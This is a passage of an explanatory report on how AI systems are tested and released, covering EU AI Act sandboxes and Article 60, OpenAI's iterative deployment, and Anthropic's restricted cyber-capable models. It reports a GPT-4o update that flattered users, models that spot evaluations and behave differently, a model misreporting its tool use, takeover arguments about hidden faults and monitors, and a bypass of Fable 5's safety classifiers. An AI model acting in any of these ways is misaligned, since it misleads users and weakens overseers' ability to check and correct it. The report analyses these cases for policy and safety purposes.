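Utah has since changed how it sets up such pilots. In October, Nolla Health began offering an app that prescribes eight acne creams and gels to new patients. A physician checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, the next 400 patients' weekly, and then at least 10% each month. Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, HealthDay reports, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. The state has also brought in outside evaluators for its health pilots, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring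 AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Utah negotiates these safeguards with each company, while the European Union sets its conditions for real-world trials in law.

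## The EU's rules for testing AI in real-world conditions

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024, places its heaviest product requirements on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or forms part of a medical device. Developers will have to meet standards for data, accuracy and human oversight before they sell these systems. Article 2 generally exempts testing before sale, but not testing in real-world conditions, according to AGORA's archive copy of the law, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Under Article 57, a developer that wants to try a high-risk system on real people before selling it can join a regulatory sandbox, where a regulator supervises the work. Under Articles 60 and 61, it can also run its own test outside a sandbox, with a regulator's approval and the participants' consent.

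### Sandboxes under Article 57

A regulatory sandbox is a voluntary programme in which a company develops and tests a new system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. British financial regulators introduced the idea in 2016, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026).

ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* gives the current rules. The company and the regulator first agree a plan. The regulator then advises the company on the law, looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and checks whether the measures against them work. If nobody can reduce a significant risk effectively, the regulator can suspend the testing or end it. The company must still pay for damage it causes to others. But if it keeps to the plan and follows the regulator's guidance in good faith, the authorities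 cannot fine it for breaking the Act, so it has less reason to hide a fault than Cruise had in San Francisco.

A sandbox can consist entirely of simulation, which makes it controlled testing. It becomes supervised deployment only if the plan includes real use. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act gives little detail on how to test in either case. When a company processes personal data under the sandbox's special data rules, the results must not lead to decisions about the people concerned, a restriction that WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) calls particularly challenging. Like a hospital's silent trial, such a test does not show how people respond to the system's advice.

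At the end of a sandbox, the regulator writes an exit report. Authorities that later check the system must count the report in its favour and speed up their assessment to a reasonable extent. Article 57 lists five objectives for sandboxes: improving legal certainty, sharing good practice, supporting innovation and competitiveness, helping regulators learn, and speeding up access to the market. Safety is not among them, although the regulator has to look for risks during the sandbox. A sandbox therefore helps to find flaws and speeds up full release, which is worthwhile only if the testing was thorough enough.

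### The conditions in Article 60

Article 60 is closer to the supervised trial in the invented example. The table lists the article's main conditions and the quantity in the example that each mostly affects. The "authority" is the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale.

| Condition | What the developer or authority must do | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The developer submits a testing plan and the authority approves it. Silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless national law requires an express authorisation. | Size of harm in the trial |
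| Registration | The developer enters the test in an EU database under a unique number. | Ability to stop, since authorities know which tests are running |
| Time limit | The test lasts no longer than necessary, and six months at most. The developer can extend it by up to six months after notifying the authority and explaining why. | Size of harm, at some cost to detection |
| Consent | Participants give informed consent beforehand and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Police tests are exempt if asking would make the test impossible, but they must then have no negative effect on the people involved, and the tester must delete those people's data. | Size of harm |
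| Vulnerable people | The developer appropriately protects participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability. | Size of harm |
| Oversight | The developer, and any organisation using the system in the test, oversee it through people with suitable qualifications, training and authority. | Size of harm and detection rate |
| Reversible outputs | People can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. | Recoverability |
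| Serious incidents | The developer reports them and reduces the danger at once, or else suspends or ends the test. | Detection rate and ability to stop |
| Power to suspend | The authority can inspect without notice, demand changes, and suspend or end the test. The developer must have a procedure for recalling the system promptly. | Ability to stop |
| Liability | The developer is liable for damage under EU and national law. | Recoverability, through compensation |

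The developer must also have a base or a legal representative in the EU, safeguard data it sends abroad, sign an agreement with any participating organisation, and report the final outcome to the authority.

Article 60 limits how long a test can run but sets no cap on the number of people in it, leaving scale to the test plan. The plan has to describe the population and area it covers, and an authority can object. But in a country that accepts tacit approval after 30 days, an overworked authority might never read the plan. The Art of Service's *Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions* describes the same 30-day rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit instead caps scale and rises as the regulator learns.

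The time limit restricts what a company can learn from a test as well as the harm the test can do. Suppose a company tests a recruitment system on 2,000 applicants over six months and finds no serious error. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used for cars, the true error rate could still be as high as about one in 670. Another six months at the same pace, again with no serious error, would lower that limit to about one in 1,340. If employers later used the system on a million applicants a year, those rates would produce roughly 1,500 and 750 serious errors a year. Effects that build up over several years, like those Gans describes for social media, may not show up at all in either test period.

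Requiring consent has a similar drawback. *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires that participants receive clear information about the test's nature, aims and duration, any inconvenience to them, their rights and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. Volunteers may differ from the people the finished system will affect, and anyone who withdraws can demand the immediate deletion of their personal data. The people most likely to withdraw are those the system served badly, so their records may be the most informative. Testers therefore have reason to record faults as they appear, without personal details, but the possible loss of records does not seem a strong reason to weaken consent.

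The condition on reversible outputs probably matters most. In the invented example, the possibility of unrecoverable harm raised the break-even chance to about 0.86. If the trial could do no such harm, it would fall to about 0.29, even if full use could still cause that harm. In practice the condition will hold only partly. For example, a recruiter can reconsider a rejected applicant only until someone else has the job.

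Under Article 60, the deadlines for reporting serious incidents are the same as for products on sale. The Council of the EU's text of Article 73 requires developers to report an incident as soon as they establish a likely link to the system, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A serious incident means actual harm or a breach of fundamental rights law, so developers don't have to report near misses under this rule. Faults like those of Waymo's cars in closed lanes might therefore lead to no incident reports.

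### Which systems can use Article 60

At first Article 60 covered only the systems in the Act's Annex III, which are high-risk because of their use in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, policing, migration and justice. In July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended it to certain products with their own EU safety laws, including medical devices, lifts and toys. Those laws still apply, so a clinical tool that counts as a medical device would also have to satisfy the rules on medical trials.

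A new Article 60a covers real-world tests of AI in cars, aircraft and trains, and in machinery, which the Omnibus moved into the same group. Each country can decide whether to allow these tests. If it does, it must require the developer and the authority to agree on a plan, so the authority's silence does not count as approval. It must also apply most of the conditions in the table. The two missing conditions are registration in the EU database and reversible outputs. Leaving out reversibility is understandable, since the effects of a car braking too late cannot be undone. But it removes the main protection against unrecoverable harm from the systems most able to kill someone during a test. That leaves a general duty to ensure a high level of protection, and the separate laws on vehicles, to guard against such harm.

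Article 60 covers AI systems with a high-risk purpose, not general-purpose models such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A company that builds a recruitment tool on a language model can test the tool under Article 60. But a developer that gives a new model to a few thousand ordinary users needs no approval under that article, and those users get none of its protections. The Act regulates general-purpose models separately once they are on the market.

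The Omnibus does allow the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models, to set up an EU-level sandbox for systems whose developer also made the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as policing and critical infrastructure. A chatbot could qualify. The AI Office is not required to open such a sandbox, and smaller companies would have priority.

### The position in late 2026

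The Omnibus gave countries another year to open a national sandbox, until 2 August 2027. It delayed the requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It did not delay the testing rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the extended testing framework took effect.

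So the rules for testing a recruitment system apply 16 months before the rules for selling one. Until December 2027, a company can launch the system without meeting the high-risk requirements, though it must still follow data protection and employment law. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Even after 2027, developers of most Annex III systems will assess their own compliance without an outside body.

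An authority that refuses a test of a recruitment system does not keep the system off the market. The company is likely to release it anyway, which favours permitting the test if it is rigorous. Because of the gap between the dates, a company with a finished product also has little legal reason to apply for a test before December 2027, though it may want the evidence.

Few sandboxes have opened. Marcelin cites an August 2025 count by Deirdre Ahern in which only Spain had one running, five countries were setting theirs up and 16 had not announced plans. Spain's sandbox took in 12 high-risk systems. Denmark also runs a sandbox, but it deals mainly with data protection. Lupa.cz's *V Česku bude možné už letos testovat umělou inteligenci bez hrozby pokut* reports that the agency that will operate the Czech sandbox confirmed it would open in August 2026. Germany has so far run only a simulated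 sandbox, which the national regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists on its page *AI regulatory sandboxes* along with its part in a European pilot.

Unless a developer agrees to publish its entry, only the authorities and the Commission can see that an Article 60 test has been registered in the EU database. Mishcon de Reya's *Information to be submitted upon the registration of high-risk AI systems* lists what an entry must contain: the identification number, contact details, a short description of the system, a summary of the test plan, and any suspension or termination. Entries do not have to include results, so other developers could not learn from those results even if the register were public.

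### Criticisms, replies and the evidence on safety

The low number of participants has several causes. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* points to weak capacity in national authorities, poor coordination between them, and sandboxes that do not attract developers. The law firm Taylor Wessing says taking part could be very complex and challenging. Marcelin adds that companies may pick the least strict country if authorities have unequal resources. The EU has responded by widening Article 60 and allowing the AI Office's sandbox, to make testing more accessible, and by drafting common rules for all national sandboxes. These changes should bring in more systems, but they will not by themselves improve how well each test finds faults.

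Consent is hard to apply in public places. The Act defines the subject of a test as a person who participates in it. A company testing a driverless shuttle can ask the passengers for consent, but it cannot ask everyone who might step in front of the shuttle. One can argue that no useful road test could get everyone's consent, and that the other conditions protect bystanders. This argument is fair for most Article 60 systems, because their outputs are reversible. It is much weaker for the shuttle, which would fall under Article 60a, where neither consent nor reversibility protects passers-by from a fault.

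The third complaint is that lessons are not shared widely. The Commission and Spain began their joint pilot in October 2022, yet *Regulatory Sandbox*, a German trade article, finds that the experience had hardly reached other countries. This is partly because, under the rules, an exit report becomes public only if the company and the authority both agree, and even the Commission needs the company's agreement to read it. However, national authorities have to publish annual reports on their sandboxes, or summaries of those reports, including incidents and lessons learnt. Marcelin also notes that Spain's authority published guidelines for developers in December 2025 based on its first systems. Article 60 tests have no equivalent public report.

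In September 2026 the Commission proposed a non-binding recommendation on regulatory sandboxes of all kinds, including those for AI. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) interprets it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Member states agreed on the text on 4 December. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* reports that it calls for exchange of good practice, guidance on evaluating results, and procedures to stop harmful experiments.

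*Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) objects more broadly that the Act has become a space for constant experimentation, which makes the law less stable. The objection has force here, though learning requires some instability and a rule that could never change would be worse. The Omnibus moved the main deadlines only days before the first was due.

No evidence yet shows that either route makes AI systems safer. Marcelin cites studies of financial technology in which sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and raised venture investment, but neither result measures harm to customers. Spain's 12 systems are far too few to show an effect. If one in ten had a serious flaw, as in the invented example, the sandbox would have had one or two flawed systems to find. Article 60 is newer still. A six-month test that began on the first possible day, 2 August 2026, would not finish until February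 2027.

Some countries could produce better evidence cheaply. The Czech sandbox, for example, will choose among applicants. If it had more suitable applicants than places, it could draw lots and later compare faults and complaints between the systems it admitted and those it turned away.

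## Chatbots released in stages, from GPT-2 to 2026

The EU's testing rules do not apply when a developer gives a new chatbot to ordinary users, so the developer largely decides how long to test and how quickly to widen access. OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases a series of increasingly capable systems, watches how people use each one, and applies what it learns to make the next one safer.

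### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives three reasons for releasing models in stages. The company learns from real use about faults and misuse that it could not have predicted from theory or laboratory experiments. Society has time to adapt because new abilities arrive in small steps. The public also benefits from the models. The document implies a fourth reason, that a mistake with a weak model usually does less harm than the same mistake with a strong one, so it is better to make it early.

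The argument depends on AI improving gradually. OpenAI used to expect a sudden jump to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all intellectual tasks. In that case, it would learn little from weak systems about the one that mattered, and it would be sensible to treat every system more cautiously than its abilities seemed to require. OpenAI now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and expects to learn from each one how to handle the next. It accepts that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones, and says that some future models may be too risky for general release, in which case it might give them only to trusted users.

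In the invented example, the lessons from a trial help only the system on trial. If they also make later systems safer, permitting the trial is worth more. But iterative deployment is not always supervised deployment, because it doesn't limit the number of users. A new version of ChatGPT can reach every user within a day or two, and the harm then stays small only if the model is too weak to do much damage.

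*OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reported objections from outside OpenAI. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said the approach works best when developers release often and change little each time, a condition OpenAI's models may not meet. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public".

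OpenAI's best example of learning from use came from inside the company. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which staff first used on a limited scale. They saw unwanted behaviour that OpenAI's tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. This supports small, monitored trials that can be stopped, but it is weak evidence for releasing each new model to everyone.

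### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI first released a language model in stages in 2019. GPT-2 could write poetry and a few coherent paragraphs, and the company feared that people would use it maliciously. In February it withheld the full model but gave a few news outlets access to a demonstration. It later published a partial version, then the full model some months later. Many academic researchers thought the warnings were exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

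OpenAI now says it handled GPT-2 as it did because it then believed AI progress would come in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who took part in the release decisions and later led OpenAI's policy research, disputes this. In posts on X reported by Nolan, he said that the staged release already was iterative deployment, with OpenAI sharing lessons at each step, and that nobody based it on a theory of sudden progress. He worries that the new account treats concerns as alarmist unless someone can prove imminent danger.

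GPT-2 caused no famous disaster, but that may have been because the model was harmless or because caution gave people time to prepare. OpenAI also had less control over the staged release than it would have had over a supervised trial, because it could not take back a version that people had already downloaded.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with whatever they said. It also reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that it supported outright delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a case from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of someone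 pretending to have an eating disorder.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to training. The last stage of training scores a model's answers with a set of reward signals and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery, because users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

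The update went through four kinds of check before release.

| Check | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat and personality, on prepared sets of questions | Generally good |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to staff who spent time talking to it | Some said that it felt slightly off, and some disliked its tone and style, but nobody named flattery as the problem |
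| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers about subjects such as suicide and health | No obstacle to launch, and no test of flattery |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the good numbers. It went with the numbers, and later called this the wrong decision.

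Staff monitored the new version over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that something had gone wrong. Late that night they reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The worst of the problem therefore lasted about three days. OpenAI has not estimated how many people took bad advice in that time.

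The main failure was the lack of a test for sycophancy before launch. A tester could have revealed the fault by giving the old and new versions the same bad plan and comparing how warmly each praised it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for its models already discouraged it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not yet turned that work into a check before launch. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy to its release process.

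The episode is even less reassuring about small trials. The A/B test was a small supervised deployment, and it counted the fault as a success because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery. The problem came to light only after OpenAI released the model to everyone and users complained publicly. OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time (quoted in Willison, 2025). A short trial judged by ratings would have the same weakness. OpenAI also plans an optional early stage for users who want to give direct feedback, which may work better because users can explain in writing what is wrong.

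Wide use did teach OpenAI something that would have been hard to learn otherwise. OpenAI says many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Without knowing this, a test writer would have had less reason to check how the model treats a lonely or angry user. So real-world use can show which tests to write, even when such a test could have caught the fault.

### Why tests and real use give different results

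The GPT-4o update illustrates the evaluation gap between tests and real use that Bengio and colleagues describe. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measure part of this gap and give three causes. Tests cover too few of the ways people use a model. Researchers often choose test questions because they are likely to provoke failures, so the failure rate on them is a poor guide to the rate among ordinary users. And models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

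To measure the last of these, the researchers collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 in various ordinary tests and in real conversations, then asked a separate copy of the model which came from tests. They also used automatic monitors to search the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before answering.

| Sign that the model could recognise a test | Real conversations | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| The separate copy classified the transcript as a test | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
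| The reasoning discussed how people were overseeing or scoring the model | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76% |
| The reasoning stated that someone was evaluating the model's conduct | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8%, in tests for deception and cheating |

The first row is less alarming than it looks because the copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py", and a model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted. The last row is more troubling because nobody had asked GPT-5.2 whether it was in a test. Monitors also judged that the model's suspicion of being tested affected its decisions more often in tests of its conduct than in realistic conversations. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, more tests of the same kind would make it look safer without revealing much about its behaviour in use.

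### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues propose narrowing the gap with a method they call deployment simulation. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. An unreleased model then writes the next reply, which the user never sees. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and other programs count how often known kinds occur. These counts serve as forecasts, which the researchers check after release by repeating the counts on real conversations.

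The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment and lying about the use of a tool. The baseline was an older type of test, built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. That test covered only nine of the 20 kinds.

In 13 cases, one of those nine kinds of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the older tests in seven (54%), barely better than chance. The simulation's one mistake was to predict less sexual content from GPT-5.2, which produced about two-thirds more. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older tests in 16. The simulation's forecasts of how often each problem would occur were usually within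 a factor of two to five of the real rate.

The method did not beat the simplest forecast, which is that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the method was closer on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. Many rates had hardly changed, which favours a forecast of no change. Where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method was closer in eight of 11 cases. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, but they improved the method after GPT-5.4's release, though before anyone on the team had seen the results, and corrected errors afterwards. They therefore caution against treating the final comparison with the older tests as confirmation.

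The largest error concerned what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases in every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, 21 times as high. Most of the error seems to come from differences between the simulated software and the real service, and the researchers estimate that without them the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The method's best success also involved calculator hacking, though this is a single behaviour and a fairly common one. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team found that an audit of simulated conversations would have exposed it before that model's release.

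Rare faults are much harder to find this way. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The audit of real conversations after GPT-5.4's release covered about 700,000 replies. Even that could rule out only new faults that occur at least once in 35,000 replies, assuming the auditing program catches every fault that appears ten times or more. The audit could miss a fault that occurs once in 40,000 replies, which would happen 2,500 times a day on a service that gives 100 million replies a day.

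Agents, which act through other software, present a different problem. If researchers let an unreleased model change real files or send real messages, the simulation could cause the harm it was meant to predict. Otherwise, they have to simulate the response of every tool the model uses. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to simulate these responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge program, also based on GPT-5.4, then compared pairs of real and simulated sessions. It mistook the simulated session for the real one in 11.6% of pairs, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. When the simulating model could also consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, though a different judge might have noticed more differences.

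The digital bank Nubank uses a simpler version for its customer service agents. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that the bank can run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes, and that these have caught failed tool calls and a faulty configuration. The simulations use stand-ins for any tool that changes something, such as a customer's account, so they cannot test side effects or delays and would not have found the slow responses that troubled Penda's clinics in Nairobi. Nubank still measures each new version on live customers before deciding whether to keep it.

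Simulation now helps further testing find more problems, which raises the break-even chance for supervised use. A routine ChatGPT update may therefore need a live trial less than one did in 2025.

But the simulation requires conversations from an earlier release, which a company launching its first product does not have. The forecasts are also less reliable when a new model can do things the old one could not, because people will ask it for things that appear in no past conversation. The first supervised trial of a new kind of system therefore provides material for testing its successors, a benefit left out of the invented example.

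Outside researchers have a similar problem, because developers keep users' conversations private. Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users of older models had agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. That is accurate enough for a rough independent check on a chatbot, but nobody has shown that the method works for agents.

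### Faults that stay hidden and failures nobody survives

Iterative deployment works only if people can see what goes wrong and are still able to fix it. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that the most dangerous AI systems are those whose problems people cannot see or can no longer fix. Engineers in most fields try a design, watch it fail and improve it. Wentworth says that if this works for AI too, humanity probably survives, so people who want to prevent a catastrophe should concentrate on the cases where it fails.

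One such case is a system that hides its faults. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers soon stop the software from reporting errors, and customers are no better off. He thinks training a model on human approval has the same effect, since it removes the faults people notice and leaves or even encourages those they overlook. GPT-4o's flattery fits this description closely. OpenAI trained the model partly on users' approval and then relied on users' approval to check it. The flattery came to light within days because it was so blatant, and a subtler version might have remained.

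People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator and never thinks to ask whether others could turn it into a bomb. The generator works perfectly in every test. Like Collingridge, Wentworth also cites leaded petrol as an example of harm that no short trial could have revealed.

To include faults like these in the invented example, suppose that testing and supervised use both miss the same quarter of all serious flaws. Supervised use then finds 60% of flaws instead of 80%, and further testing finds 22.5% instead of 30%. The expected harm from permitting the trial rises from 2.1 to 4.1 units, the expected harm from restricting it becomes 7.75p, and the break-even chance rises from 0.30 to about 0.53. Wentworth's objection weakens the case for supervised use, but it gives no reason to prefer more tests of the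 usual kind, which would miss the same flaws. It is a better argument for methods that look inside a model, and for waiting if those methods are improving.

The second part of the objection is that some failures could leave nobody able to learn from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, writes in *AGI Ruin* about having to succeed on the "first critical try". His later book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, separates the time before an AI could overpower humanity from the time after. An online supplement to the book compares the problem to choosing a dictator. You could test your colleague Bob by making him mock dictator of a small town, but he would know the townspeople could still stop him, so his good behaviour there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

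Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, replied to the book in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* and in the discussion that followed. He expects many generations of AI systems, each a little more capable and trusted with a little more responsibility. The danger would come without warning only if every generation hid its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. Barak thinks it much more likely that people would see a series of failures of increasing size, so if things went badly, humanity would have missed many chances to prevent it.

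His critics in the discussion answer that visible failures do not help if developers only patch them. Each patch makes misbehaviour rarer, which looks like progress, but may leave the cause in place. One critic adds that a monitor could catch every scheme by weaker models and still miss one by an AI able to take over, because nobody can test the monitor on such an AI until it exists. Barak replies that AI will acquire dangerous abilities one at a time, so the earlier lessons will not all stop applying at once.

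In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano takes a position between them. He accepts that there may be a first critical try, but argues that researchers can learn something before it. For example, they can build small models that deceive on purpose and study how to catch them. He worries more about incentives. A company can build a profitable product without solving the underlying problem, so its failures will not force it to look for a solution the way a collapsed bridge forces an engineer to.

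Few people claim that learning from use is bound to work for the most powerful systems. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth, argues only that nobody can know it will fail. It offers guesses of how likely three problems are to ruin even an extremely careful project: 25% for sudden jumps in ability, 50% for deception, and 70% for confusion about what to aim for. If these are independent, the project succeeds about 11% of the time. The numbers are intuitions, but they come from someone arguing against Wentworth's pessimism.

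These arguments matter much less for a chatbot that flatters people than for a model that can attack computer systems. OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update in a day, and nobody thinks it threatened humanity. Barak's prediction is also testable. If he is right, AI systems should fail in visible and increasingly serious ways well before they can do unlimited damage. Some of the failures in 2026 happened before the models were released to the public.

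## Claude Mythos Preview, given first to selected users only

In early 2026, Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude Mythos Preview proved unusually good at finding security flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Those skills help the people who repair software as much as the people who attack it. A break-in carried out with a model's help can't be undone, unlike the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, which OpenAI could reverse within a day. Anthropic therefore withheld the model from the public and gave it to organisations that look after important software, so that they could fix their own weaknesses first.

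### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026), naming eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly 40 more organisations responsible for critical software would get access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

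Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting the model. It believed Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. It also expected other developers, some of them less careful, to have similar models soon, so defenders needed to start repairs early. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but it wanted to offer models of the same class to everyone eventually, once it had built safeguards to block dangerous requests. It planned to try those safeguards on a weaker model, where a failure would do less harm.

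The partners in this trial were mostly looking for faults in their own software, whereas a safety driver watches for faults in the car. A bank that fixes a flaw in April is still protected from that flaw when a rival AI developer releases an equally capable model in May. The invented example leaves out this benefit because its trial improves only the system being tested.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

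In a 22 May update, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using Anthropic's previous best model.

Anthropic had also run Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its figures for serious flaws in those projects show how much work comes after finding one.

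| Stage reached by 22 May | Serious flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported a flaw that it rated serious | 6,202 |
| Outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, checked the report | 1,752 |
| The check confirmed that the flaw was real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic told the project's maintainers | about 530 |
| Maintainers patched the flaw | 75 |

Some of the 530 had skipped the outside check because maintainers asked for reports directly. If the unchecked reports are as reliable as the checked ones, the 6,202 include nearly 3,900 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched about 2% of them. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, since maintainers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before it is made public. Its count also probably missed some unannounced patches. But Anthropic also described an overloaded system, in which a serious flaw took two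 weeks to patch on average and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

A closed test could have shown that the model finds flaws, but probably not that volunteers could not keep up with it. Similarly, use in Penda's clinics showed that clinicians left sound advice unread. By contrast, companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic did not say how many were serious, and it attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code.

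This shortage of people to fix flaws strengthens the case for restricting access. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, defenders would have added more flaws to the queue for repair, while attackers could have used any they found immediately.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

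### Fable 5's release, suspension and return

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public. Fable 5's main safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI programs that block requests and answers that look like dangerous cyber work. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a lightly disguised attack would also fail.

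The US government intervened three days after the release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own staff, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order did not affect its other models.

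Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. On that evidence, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic ran the tests while trying to get its product back on sale, although it says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

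The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

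The episode shows that a government can have a model withdrawn within hours if it runs on servers the developer controls. But the order was a crude way to reduce risk, since it cut off defenders along with everyone else. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of a model called GLM-5.2 on 13 June, a day after the order. No government could suspend access to weights that had already been published.

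Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The objection is reasonable, because Anthropic says that probably no model can resist every bypass, and a rule requiring that would stop all releases. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a bypass partly by how much more it lets a user do than existing tools allow. That would be a better test if someone other than the developer did the scoring.

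### OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6

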